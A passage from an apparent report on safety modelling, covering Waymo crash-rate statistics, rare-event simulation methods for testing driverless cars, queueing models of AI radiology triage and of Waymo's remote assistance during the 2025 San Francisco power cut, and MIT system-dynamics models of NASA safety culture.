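The arithmetic still holds, but fleets are far larger than in 2016. Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The Chinese service Apollo Go had reached 190 million driverless kilometres (118 million miles) by February, according to CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026). Only Waymo's miles are much use for estimating crash rates, because the Chinese government releases no crash data.

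People have died in crashes involving Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. These deaths count towards Waymo's figures regardless of who was at fault, because the figures for human drivers include such deaths too.

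At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have at most one death about one time in five, so a count that low would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately.

Serious injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the table above, 3 observed crashes are compatible with an average of up to 7.75, which is 13% of 58. So if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 87%, even allowing for luck. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%.

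National crash rates for human drivers can't be compared directly with Waymo's. When two human drivers collide, the national statistics count one crash and the miles of both vehicles, but a collision between a Waymo and a human driver is counted against the Waymo's miles alone. Overlooking this difference can make the driverless car look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo avoids the error by counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most.

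Another objection, which Koopman raises in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, is that Waymo runs new cars, which are safer than the average vehicle on the road. This seems to matter little for injuries. A study cited by Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

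The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

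### Why counting simulated crashes takes so long

A simulation can cover far more miles than a fleet, but counting crashes in it runs into the same statistics. If each run has probability p of a crash, n runs produce about n × p crashes, and the standard error of that count is roughly its square root. The relative error is therefore

relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

To bring the relative standard error down to 10%, the simulation has to produce 100 crashes, which takes 100/p runs, where p is the probability of a crash in one run. At the human death rate, with one mile per run, that is about 9 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a real fleet would need nearly the same distance, 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% at 95% confidence. That 20% margin is about two standard errors, so it corresponds to a standard error of about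 10%.

Comparing two versions of the software is even harder if they are similar. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a car that is 5% safer, they estimate 215 billion miles.

### Importance sampling

NLR's runway studies saved runs by starting each one in a dangerous situation. Importance sampling is more general. It makes dangerous events more frequent throughout the simulation and gives each run a weight that corrects for the change:

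weight = probability of the run's random events in normal traffic / their probability in the altered simulation

estimated crash probability = sum of the weights of the runs that crashed / number of all runs

Suppose a car can crash only if the car ahead brakes hard (1 trip in 1,000) and a vehicle alongside blocks the way out (1 trip in 100). When both happen, one trip in ten ends in a crash. The probability of a crash is then one in a million per trip, and plain simulation would need 100 million trips to estimate it to within 10%.

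If the simulation instead makes each of the two events happen on half of all trips, both happen on a quarter of them. One trip in 40 then ends in a crash, so 4,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of (0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.00004. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00004 / 4,000, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. The standard error is still 10%, with 1/25,000 as many trips.

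The saving depends on making the right events more frequent. Suppose the car also hits a pedestrian once in a million trips when neither event occurs, so that the true crash probability is two in a million. Only about 1,000 of the 4,000 altered trips have neither event, and this crash will almost certainly not occur in any of them. The estimate then stays at one in a million, half the true value, and its standard error stays just as small. If the crash did occur once, its weight of almost 4 would make the estimate about 1,000 times higher.

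Modellers often let an algorithm choose which events to make more frequent. The cross-entropy method, for example, runs a batch of simulations, picks the runs that came closest to a crash, adjusts the probabilities to make similar runs more likely, and repeats. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018), Romani de Oliveira and Musiak of Boeing warn that such algorithms usually settle on a small region of the possibilities and may neglect others that matter, and that the resulting errors can reach many orders of magnitude.

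Long trips are also a problem because a drive contains thousands of random choices, and each run's weight is a product of ratios, one for every choice whose probability the modeller has changed. After a few hundred such changes, a handful of runs can have weights so large that they determine the estimate.

### Splitting

Splitting leaves all the probabilities as they are and copies the runs that get close to a crash. The modeller needs a measure of danger, such as the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. The procedure is as follows:

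1. Divide the path to a crash into stages, for example less than 8 seconds from a collision, then less than 6, and so on down to contact.
2. Start 1,000 runs, note what fraction reach the first stage, and save the state of the simulation at the moment they do.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and note what fraction reach the next stage.
4. Repeat until the last stage, which is the crash, and multiply all the fractions.

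If there are nine stages and one run in ten gets through each, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. That is a realistic target, since aviation's safety requirements are often about that strict. The nine stages take 9,000 runs in total and give a standard error of about 28%, if the runs in each stage are independent. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 73,000 runs, whereas plain simulation would need 100 billion, more than a million times as many.

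In practice the runs aren't fully independent, because those that restart from the same saved state have the same history up to that point. After several stages, all the remaining runs may come from one or two of the original runs. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak report that this loss of variety can make the estimate very erratic, and that often no accident occurs.

Splitting also works badly when the measure of danger is poor. If the modeller uses the gap to the car ahead, splitting will copy runs with close following and discard a run in which the road ahead is clear but a van approaching from the side is about to run a red light. Restarting also helps only if chance still affects what happens afterwards. If a program draws all its random numbers at the start of a run, every copy will repeat the original.

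### Searching for the likeliest failure

Developers often want to know how their car could crash before they ask how often it would. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for the car to crash. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a car approaching pedestrians at a crossing.

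The search algorithm controls everything in the simulation that would normally be random, such as the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step it chooses a disturbance and receives a penalty, which is larger for less likely disturbances. If a run ends without a collision, it receives a further penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed. Over many runs, the algorithm learns to cause collisions with the most likely disturbances it can find. The penalties are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A collision that needs one 1-in-10,000 event is therefore penalised less than one that needs two 1-in-1,000 events.

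The most likely failure can account for a small part of the total probability of a crash. Suppose it has a probability of one in a million, and there are 10,000 other ways to crash with a probability of one in ten million each. Together, the others have a probability of one in 1,000. A search for the most likely failure gives developers one scenario to fix. To estimate how often the car crashes, they would need importance sampling, splitting or a great many plain runs. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the algorithm may have searched the wrong scenarios.

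### Other road users as agents

A traffic simulation is an ABM in which cars, cyclists and pedestrians are the agents. The software under test controls one of the cars, and the simulation often advances in steps of a tenth of a second. Analysts need another model to estimate injuries from the simulated collisions, and it usually relies on how abruptly each vehicle's speed changes. This step matters because in 41% of the crashes that Waymo has to report, the change was less than 1 mile per hour.

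Replaying recorded traffic is simpler, but recorded drivers can't react. If the tested car brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind drives into it, although a real driver might have slowed down. Replay works better for reconstructing a particular crash. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal crashes that the software would cause on trips where the human driver had no trouble.

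Modellers long relied on fixed rules for agents that react. The widely used Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. The model is designed to avoid collisions, and in normal use its simulated drivers never run into the car in front.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues combined reactive traffic with importance sampling. They started from a traffic model based on recorded human driving and trained some of the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in, when these were most likely to lead to a crash. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. Because almost all driving is uneventful, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined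 the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. The vehicles departed from normal behaviour only at critical moments, which kept the importance-sampling weights from becoming too large.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real automated car on test tracks, among simulated vehicles that its software treated as real. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as plain testing, which would reduce 9 billion miles to between 90,000 and 9 million. The weights make the estimate unbiased, but only with respect to the traffic model they started with.

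More recent work has concentrated on the traffic model. Researchers now often train simulated road users much as they train language models, by having a network predict the next movement from recordings. Small errors then accumulate, and after a few seconds an agent can be in a position that no recorded driver was ever in. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, reduced this drift by letting the network drive in simulation and training it to steer back towards what the recorded driver did. Their network, with 7 million parameters, outperformed one of the same type with 102 million and ranked first at the time on Waymo's public benchmark for simulated road users. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, which are scored on how realistic the speeds, distances and manoeuvres are.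 But the recordings contain hardly any crashes, so a high score is little evidence that the agents crash as often as people do, or in the same ways.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes a driving network trained without human data. The network learned over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in traffic made up of copies of itself, and then averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. It also did well on recorded scenes with human drivers. However, the 17.5-year figure is for the simulated traffic, which lacks the drunk and distracted drivers found on real roads.

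In February 2026, Waymo adopted a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating virtual worlds. The simulator produces camera and lidar (laser distance measurement) data for scenes that Waymo's cars rarely encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Developers can use it to see how a car would respond to these scenes, but they need another source for how often the scenes occur.

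### When simulated drivers pay too much attention

Rear-end crashes show how leaving a behaviour out of a model affects its estimate of the crash rate. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those 48 the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Waymo's cars probably drove at least 100 million miles in that time. At exactly 100 million miles, the rate would be 0.78 crashes per million miles.

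A simulation that is perfect except that its drivers always notice the car in front would reproduce the other 30 crashes and give a rate of 0.30. After 333 million simulated miles, it would have produced about 100 crashes, and the standard error would be 0.03. Simulating a hundred times as many miles would reduce the standard error to 0.003, but the estimate would still be 0.30. Importance sampling could not help, because it makes the model's rare events more frequent, and in this model the probability of an inattentive follower is zero. Splitting could not help either, because no run would get close to such a crash.

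The gap could also mislead developers about which software is better. According to Understanding AI, when a Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious, such as by stopping where it shouldn't have. Among perfectly attentive drivers, needless braking wastes only a little time. A team that tuned its software in such traffic could produce a car that brakes too readily and gets hit more often on real roads.

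Some harm happens without any contact with the tested car. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways entered one near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles drove around it. More than two minutes after the Waymo stopped, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A simulation that counts only collisions with the tested car would record that trip as safe, because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes without contact, because police data do not list vehicles that were not hit.

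Researchers in aviation have applied an efficient sampling method to a model that turned out to be biased. *An Application of D-vine Regression for the Identification of Risky Flights* (Alnasser and Czado, 2022) describes how they simulated aircraft running off the end of a runway, using subset simulation, a form of splitting, to reach the rare long landings with fewer runs. Other researchers later compared the results with flight-recorder data and found that the simulated aircraft generally slowed down in a shorter distance than real ones, which would make overruns look rarer than they are. The model was calibrated by adjusting its inputs until the simulated distances resembled the recorded ones. The recordings covered 711 landings, enough to correct the typical distance, but by the 3/n rule, that many landings without an overrun would only show that fewer than about one in 240 ends in one.

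Driverless cars now provide more data for checking traffic simulations. Of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's figures, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, 15 were collisions between vehicles at intersections and 7 involved pedestrians. A simulation should reproduce that mix as well as the total. If it gets the total right but produces far too few front-to-rear collisions, it must produce too many crashes of some other kind, and its estimate for a new city or a new version of the software could be badly wrong.

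## Queues for human attention in radiology and driverless fleets

When a Waymo driverless taxi can't determine with confidence what to do, it can send a request to a remote employee. If many cars send requests at once, some have to wait. Hospitals have a similar problem when software flags suspicious scans for a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. The radiologist reads scans one at a time, so they can queue even though the software can process thousands at once. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have used DES to study such software.

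### Moving urgent scans up the list

Triage software searches scans for an urgent condition, such as a blood clot in the lungs, and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan.

Suppose one radiologist at a hospital can read 6 scans an hour and 4.8 arrive, with the same random variation as in the benefits office. By the same formula, a scan spends an average of 1 / (6 − 4.8) hours in the system, or 50 minutes. Reading takes 10 of those minutes, so patients wait 40 minutes on average.

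One patient in ten is ill. The software flags 90% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 18 of every 100 scans, 9 from ill patients and 9 from healthy ones. The radiologist reads flagged scans first but finishes the current scan before starting another.

A flagged scan has to wait for the scan in progress. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and a scan in progress has 10 minutes left on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it (a peculiarity of exponential reading times). That makes 8 minutes. Other flagged scans may also be ahead, and they take up 14.4% of the radiologist's time (18% of 80%). Unflagged scans have to wait for all of these and for earlier unflagged scans too. The standard formulas for a priority queue give

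wait if flagged = 8 / (1 − 0.144) = 9.3 minutes

wait if not flagged = 8 / ((1 − 0.144) × (1 − 0.8)) = 46.7 minutes

| Patients | Share of all patients | Mean wait without software | Mean wait with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 9% | 40 min | 9.3 min |
| Ill but missed by the software | 1% | 40 min | 46.7 min |
| Healthy but flagged | 9% | 40 min | 9.3 min |
| Healthy and not flagged | 81% | 40 min | 46.7 min |
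| Everyone | 100% | 40 min | 40 min |

Ill patients now wait 13 minutes on average, but the one in ten whom the software misses wait longer than before. The average wait for all patients is still 40 minutes, because sorting the list does not make the radiologist any faster.

The gain depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. At 3 scans an hour, the software cuts the mean wait of ill patients from 10 minutes to 6. At 5.7 an hour, it cuts the wait from 190 minutes to 33, but the ill patients it misses wait 229 minutes.

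### The FDA's model

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, studied almost the same hospital. They gave the triage software a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 FDA-cleared products. With one radiologist busy 80% of the time, the software shortened ill patients' 40-minute wait by about 36 minutes.

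Part of that saving comes from their model's assumption that the radiologist interrupts an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and resumes it later. If the radiologist instead finishes the current scan first, the formulas above give a saving of 29 minutes for the same software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to do this.

They checked their mathematics with a simulation called QuCAD, in which every scan enters two copies of the hospital, one with the software and one without. Each scan takes the same time to read in both, so any difference in waiting comes from the order in which scans are read. The simulation's results matched the mathematics, but that does not show that real hospitals work this way.

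In Thompson and colleagues' model, software that flags every scan or none saves no time, because the list stays in order of arrival. Emergencies that interrupt the radiologist hardly change the saving, even when they make up half of all scans, because they cause similar delays with and without the software. Thompson and colleagues also expect little change when radiologists speed up to clear a backlog. That seems doubtful, because speeding up shortens the queue, which leaves the software less time to save.

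An average can also hide very long waits. For *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues timed 1,408 X-rays at a Hamburg university hospital and used the results to simulate about a million more. Their software ranked X-rays by eight findings. The most urgent was pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. These are the times from X-ray to report for patients with a pneumothorax.

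| Order of the list | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 min | 890 min |
| Software that misses 18% and falsely flags 5% | 36 min | 1,178 min |
| Software that misses 5% and falsely flags 20% | 37 min | 1,293 min |
| First software setting, plus a maximum wait | 39 min | 979 min |

When the software misses a patient, their scan drops towards the end of the list, and every flagged scan that arrives later goes ahead of it. Making the software miss fewer patients did not shorten the longest wait, probably because those it still missed then had more false alarms in front of them. The longest wait is that of a single patient among some 38,000, so small differences in it mean little. Setting a maximum wait, after which an X-ray moved to the front of the list, worked better. It cut more than three hours off the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average.

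### Patients with a condition that no tool looks for

In the worked example, everyone without the target condition was healthy. Real lists also contain patients with other urgent conditions, and hospitals have begun to use several triage tools at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the FDA's model to cover both.

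One of their scenarios has three kinds of stroke patient and two tools, one that looks for a blocked artery and one that looks for a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and the skull. Neither looks for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that is also an emergency. Each reading takes 30 minutes and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, so without the software everyone waits two hours on average. Putting their inputs into the formulas above gives a wait of just under 40 minutes for patients with either targeted condition. Patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about 140 minutes, 20 minutes longer than without the software.

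A hospital that tested each tool only on the patients it was meant for would not notice this delay. If the subdural tool produces more false alarms, it also flags more subarachnoid patients by mistake, and with enough false alarms those patients wait less than they would without any software.

The program, multi-QuCAD, is free to download, and the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes it. Nobody has yet compared its results with records from a real hospital that uses several tools, because those records are hard to obtain. The program also treats diseases as unrelated, although having one can make another more likely.

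### What hospitals measured

The most recent study looks the most favourable. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), researchers at Changi General Hospital in Singapore had eight radiologists report on 1,054 chest X-rays, first in order of arrival and later with software that sorted the list and helped to draft the reports. Mean turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82. However, the researchers measured turnaround from the start of a radiologist's session, so these figures do not show how long patients waited.

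Faster reporting must be the main cause of the improvement, since the median time per X-ray dropped from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Sorting cannot explain most of it, because sorting leaves the overall average unchanged, and turnaround also fell for normal X-rays, from 826 minutes to 88. Sorting did have an effect within the second session, where turnaround for critical X-rays averaged 42 minutes, about half the overall figure.

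A much larger trial found no benefit for patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), randomly switched prioritisation on or off each day and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by English family doctors and other primary care staff. According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, prioritisation reduced the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

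Reports were ready 13 hours sooner, but patients then queued for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. A DES of the radiologist's list alone could have predicted the faster reports correctly and still misled a hospital about the effect on diagnosis. To avoid this, the model has to include the later queues, where most of the waiting happens. Thompson and colleagues estimate how much disability faster scan reading prevents after a stroke, which assumes that treatment starts earlier by the same amount. That assumption is more plausible for stroke, because hospitals treat it as an emergency, but it still depends on whether a treatment team is free.

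The closest test of the FDA's model comes from the University of Chicago. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) analyses 11,252 chest scans from before and after the hospital introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The table shows the mean time from scan to first report for patients who had a clot.

| | Before | After | Measured saving (95% interval) | QuCAD's prediction |
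|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 69 min | 47 min | 22 min (6 to 39) | 30 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 45 min | 42 min | 3 min (−11 to 17) | 2 min |

The match between predicted and measured savings depends on how many radiologists were available, which the hospital's records do not show. The radiologists in the study put it at three or four, and the predictions in the table are for three. In working hours, a scan arrived every 2.17 minutes and took about 6.2 minutes to read, which is enough work to keep 2.8 radiologists busy. Three would be busy 95% of the time and four only 71%, and with four QuCAD predicts almost no saving. The study therefore shows that the model can reproduce the measured savings with a plausible number of staff, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made with the number known.

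Even three radiologists would be too few on roughly one day in six, when scans arrived less than 1.6 minutes apart in working hours and keeping up would take nearly four. The before-and-after design also has weaknesses. The period with the software, from about the end of 2019 to April 2022, largely coincided with the Covid pandemic, and the researchers had to drop almost a third of the scans because the recorded times put the report before the end of the scan.

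Still, the model gives a good explanation of why hospitals have reported such different results. Thompson and colleagues list earlier studies of the same kind of software, including one that found a clear saving of 12 minutes and another that found a saving of 7 minutes, which could have been chance. The software has a long queue to reorder in a busy department but not in a quiet one. How a hospital uses the software also matters. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut them by 7.6%.

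### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. However, the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

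Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews.

### How many remote staff a fleet needs

Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the number of staff and the response times, so this example uses invented figures. Each car in a fleet of 600 makes one request an hour, so the fleet makes 10 a minute. Each request takes 30 seconds to answer, which is enough work for 5 people, and the company employs 8.

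The standard model for staffing such a team goes back to a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges, and call centres still use it. It gives the probability that all staff are busy when a request arrives, which is 17% here. The mean wait is then

mean wait = probability that all are busy × answer time / (staff − average number busy) = 0.17 × 30 / (8 − 5) = 1.7 seconds

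Only about one request in 2,400 waits longer than a minute, so the team looks more than large enough.

In the model, large fleets also need proportionally fewer spare staff, because random peaks and troughs in requests largely cancel out. To keep the same share of requests arriving when everyone is busy, the number of spare staff has to grow only with the square root of the workload. If a small fleet needs 5 people to do the work and 3 spare, a fleet 100 times as large needs about 500 and 30. But its spare staff can absorb only a 6% surge in requests, compared with 60% for the small fleet. A company that follows this rule as it grows becomes more vulnerable to anything that affects many of its cars at once.

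Erlang's model leaves out such events because it assumes independent arrivals, meaning that one car's request does not make another's more likely. This assumption is reasonable on an ordinary day, when a double-parked van in one street has nothing to do with roadworks in another. The gaps between scans on a given day in Chicago also fitted it closely. With an average of 10 requests a minute, the model would produce a minute with 30 or more about once in seven and a half years, and one with 200 practically never. A power cut could easily cause 200 requests in a minute. The modeller would not notice the problem in yearly averages either, since 200 extra requests once a year would raise the total by only 0.004%.

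### Adding a common cause

In a DES, a modeller can add the power cut as an event of its own:

1. Put the start of a power cut on the event list, with a random time, area and duration.
2. While it lasts, make every car in the area send requests much more often.
3. Stop cars that are waiting for an answer from sending new requests.
4. Let the same event slow down the answers, in case the power cut also affects the phone network.

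The next table applies the first three steps to the invented fleet. The power cut affects 200 of the 600 cars. Each of them reaches a dark junction after every three minutes of driving and, for simplicity, requests help only with those junctions. The other 400 send their usual requests, and the staff answer all requests in the order they arrive. The table shows average waits after the backlog has settled.

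| Situation | Requests a minute if nobody had to wait | Mean wait | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 2 seconds | 5 |
| Cars ask at one dark junction in ten | 13 | 12 seconds | 9 |
| Cars ask at one dark junction in five | 20 | 5 minutes | 84 |
| Cars ask at every dark junction | 73 | 15 minutes | 250 |

The staff can answer 16 requests a minute. A power cut has little effect until requests exceed that rate, when the fleet starts to come to a standstill. If cars ask for help at one dark junction in five, the staff reach their limit when a power cut affects about 120 cars. A power cut that affects 50 causes a mean wait of only 7 seconds, so the company could go through several small ones without any sign of what a large one would do. In the last row, a third of the stationary cars are outside the blackout area, waiting in the queue behind requests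 from cars inside it.

The fourth step could make things considerably worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, although Waymo's own account does not mention this. If a network failure slowed each answer from 30 seconds to a minute, the invented company would need 10 people for its ordinary requests alone, but it has only 8. The power cut would then both add requests and slow the answers, much as a single radar error disabled several safeguards in the runway study.

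Unlike in radiology, the order in which staff answer requests can change the average wait here, because cars can block one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the Waymos were doing so. Freeing the car at the front of a jam may release several behind it, while answering a car in the middle achieves nothing until the one in front has moved. A good order could therefore shorten everyone's wait. To find one, the modeller would have to add an ABM of the streets in which cars can block each other.

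Waymo's remedy corresponds to moving up the table, since cars that have information about a power cut need fewer confirmations. In the invented fleet, cutting requests from every junction to one in ten would have the same effect as hiring about 30 more people, and would be far cheaper. But the confirmations were meant to make crossings safer. The queue model treats every avoided request as a gain, so it cannot show whether cars that send fewer requests have more crashes at dark junctions. Testing for that would require a traffic simulation or data from the road.

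Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, who argues that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake. A DES could supply part of that proof. The modeller can enlarge the simulated disaster until the queue fails and report that size, without knowing how likely an earthquake is. However, the result would cover only the kinds of disruption that the modeller thought to include, such as power cuts, lost phone connections or blocked roads.

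### Fatigue, over-trust and learning

In all these models, staff work as well in the tenth hour as in the first. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of software that finds bleeding in the brain, cites research by Hanna and colleagues that links long shifts and high workloads to more reading errors. The software also performed somewhat worse during night shifts, so a model with a fixed sensitivity could overestimate the software's performance at night.

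Errors can matter more than waiting times. In the English lung cancer trial, patients waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis if both the software and the radiologist had judged the X-ray abnormal, but 106 days if only the software had, according to UCLH. If fatigue made radiologists overlook one more cancer in every 100, the extra 68 days for that patient would average out at 16 hours per patient, more than the 13 hours that prioritisation saved on the report. This calculation is rough because it treats medians as averages and the overlooked cancers were probably harder to see. The FDA's models can't represent such a loss, because they stop counting a patient's wait when the radiologist opens the scan.

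Over-trust could cause the same kind of error. In the worked example, one scan in ten belongs to an ill patient. After the software sorts the scans, half of those it flags belong to ill patients, compared with only one in 82 of the rest. A radiologist who finds nothing in dozens of unflagged scans may well start to look less carefully, and all the ill patients whom the software missed are in that group. In Singapore, the median time for a normal X-ray fell to 12 seconds. The radiologists did check the software's findings, since they removed at least one in 47% of cases, but they added a finding that it had missed in only 3%. The researchers did not compare the reports with CT scans or tissue samples, so the 3% figure could mean either that the software missed very little or that the radiologists had stopped looking for what it missed.

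These effects are fairly easy to build into a DES. At each event, the program can update how long a radiologist has been working and how many scans are waiting, and use both to set the probability of an error. It can set a different probability for unflagged scans. Finding realistic values is much harder, because hospital records show when a radiologist closed a scan but not how carefully they looked at it.

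People also change how they work once they have used a system for a while. Waymo was changing its software when it published its account three days after the power cut, so a model fitted to the day of the power cut would soon have been out of date. A hospital might respond to shorter waits by giving its radiologists other duties. In Chicago, scans in working hours needed 2.8 radiologists, so if one of the assumed three were moved elsewhere, the list would grow all day, however well the software sorted it. In most DES models, the number of staff is a fixed input. To include the hospital's decision, the modeller has to let that number depend on recent waiting times, which creates the kind of feedback loop that SD was designed to represent.

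## NASA's safety oversight after the Columbia accident

A hospital that reassigns a radiologist because waits have become short is weakening a safeguard because the safeguard works. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found the same pattern at NASA, and built SD models of the agency after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The models represent NASA as an organisation, including its budgets, staff and expectations. Neither these models nor the related models of drift and overconfidence described below were built to study AI.

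NASA set up a strong safety programme after the Apollo fire of 1967. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that the programme kept its name, but most of its important functions disappeared or passed to contractors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) had expected a vigorous safety organisation but found a safety culture struggling to maintain what was left of one.

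### Accidents as a loss of control

The MIT models rest on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who led much of the work. Leveson treats an accident as a failure to enforce a constraint, meaning a rule that keeps the system safe, rather than as a chain of failures, as an event tree does. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines had to stay on until it reached the surface. The software mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut the engines off too early, which could happen without any part breaking.

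In this theory, known as STAMP, each level of an organisation controls the one below it, as when a regulator constrains a company, managers constrain engineers, and engineers constrain a machine. Controllers need accurate reports from below because they act on what they believe is happening there. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven after the government had closed its water testing laboratory. The private laboratories that took over did not have to report contamination to the ministries, so officials still believed the water was safe.

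An analyst can find a missing report of this kind by drawing a diagram of who controls whom. The MIT team used system dynamics to study why controls that once worked decay over the years, which the diagram does not explain.

### How success reduces safety effort

The team's first model was very simple. In one reinforcing loop, successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more often. In another part, success makes people complacent, and they put less effort into safety. Accidents usually follow only years later, so the cuts seem harmless at first and managers make more of them. After an accident, managers restore the effort, and the cycle starts again. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* that NASA should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems to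 be going well.

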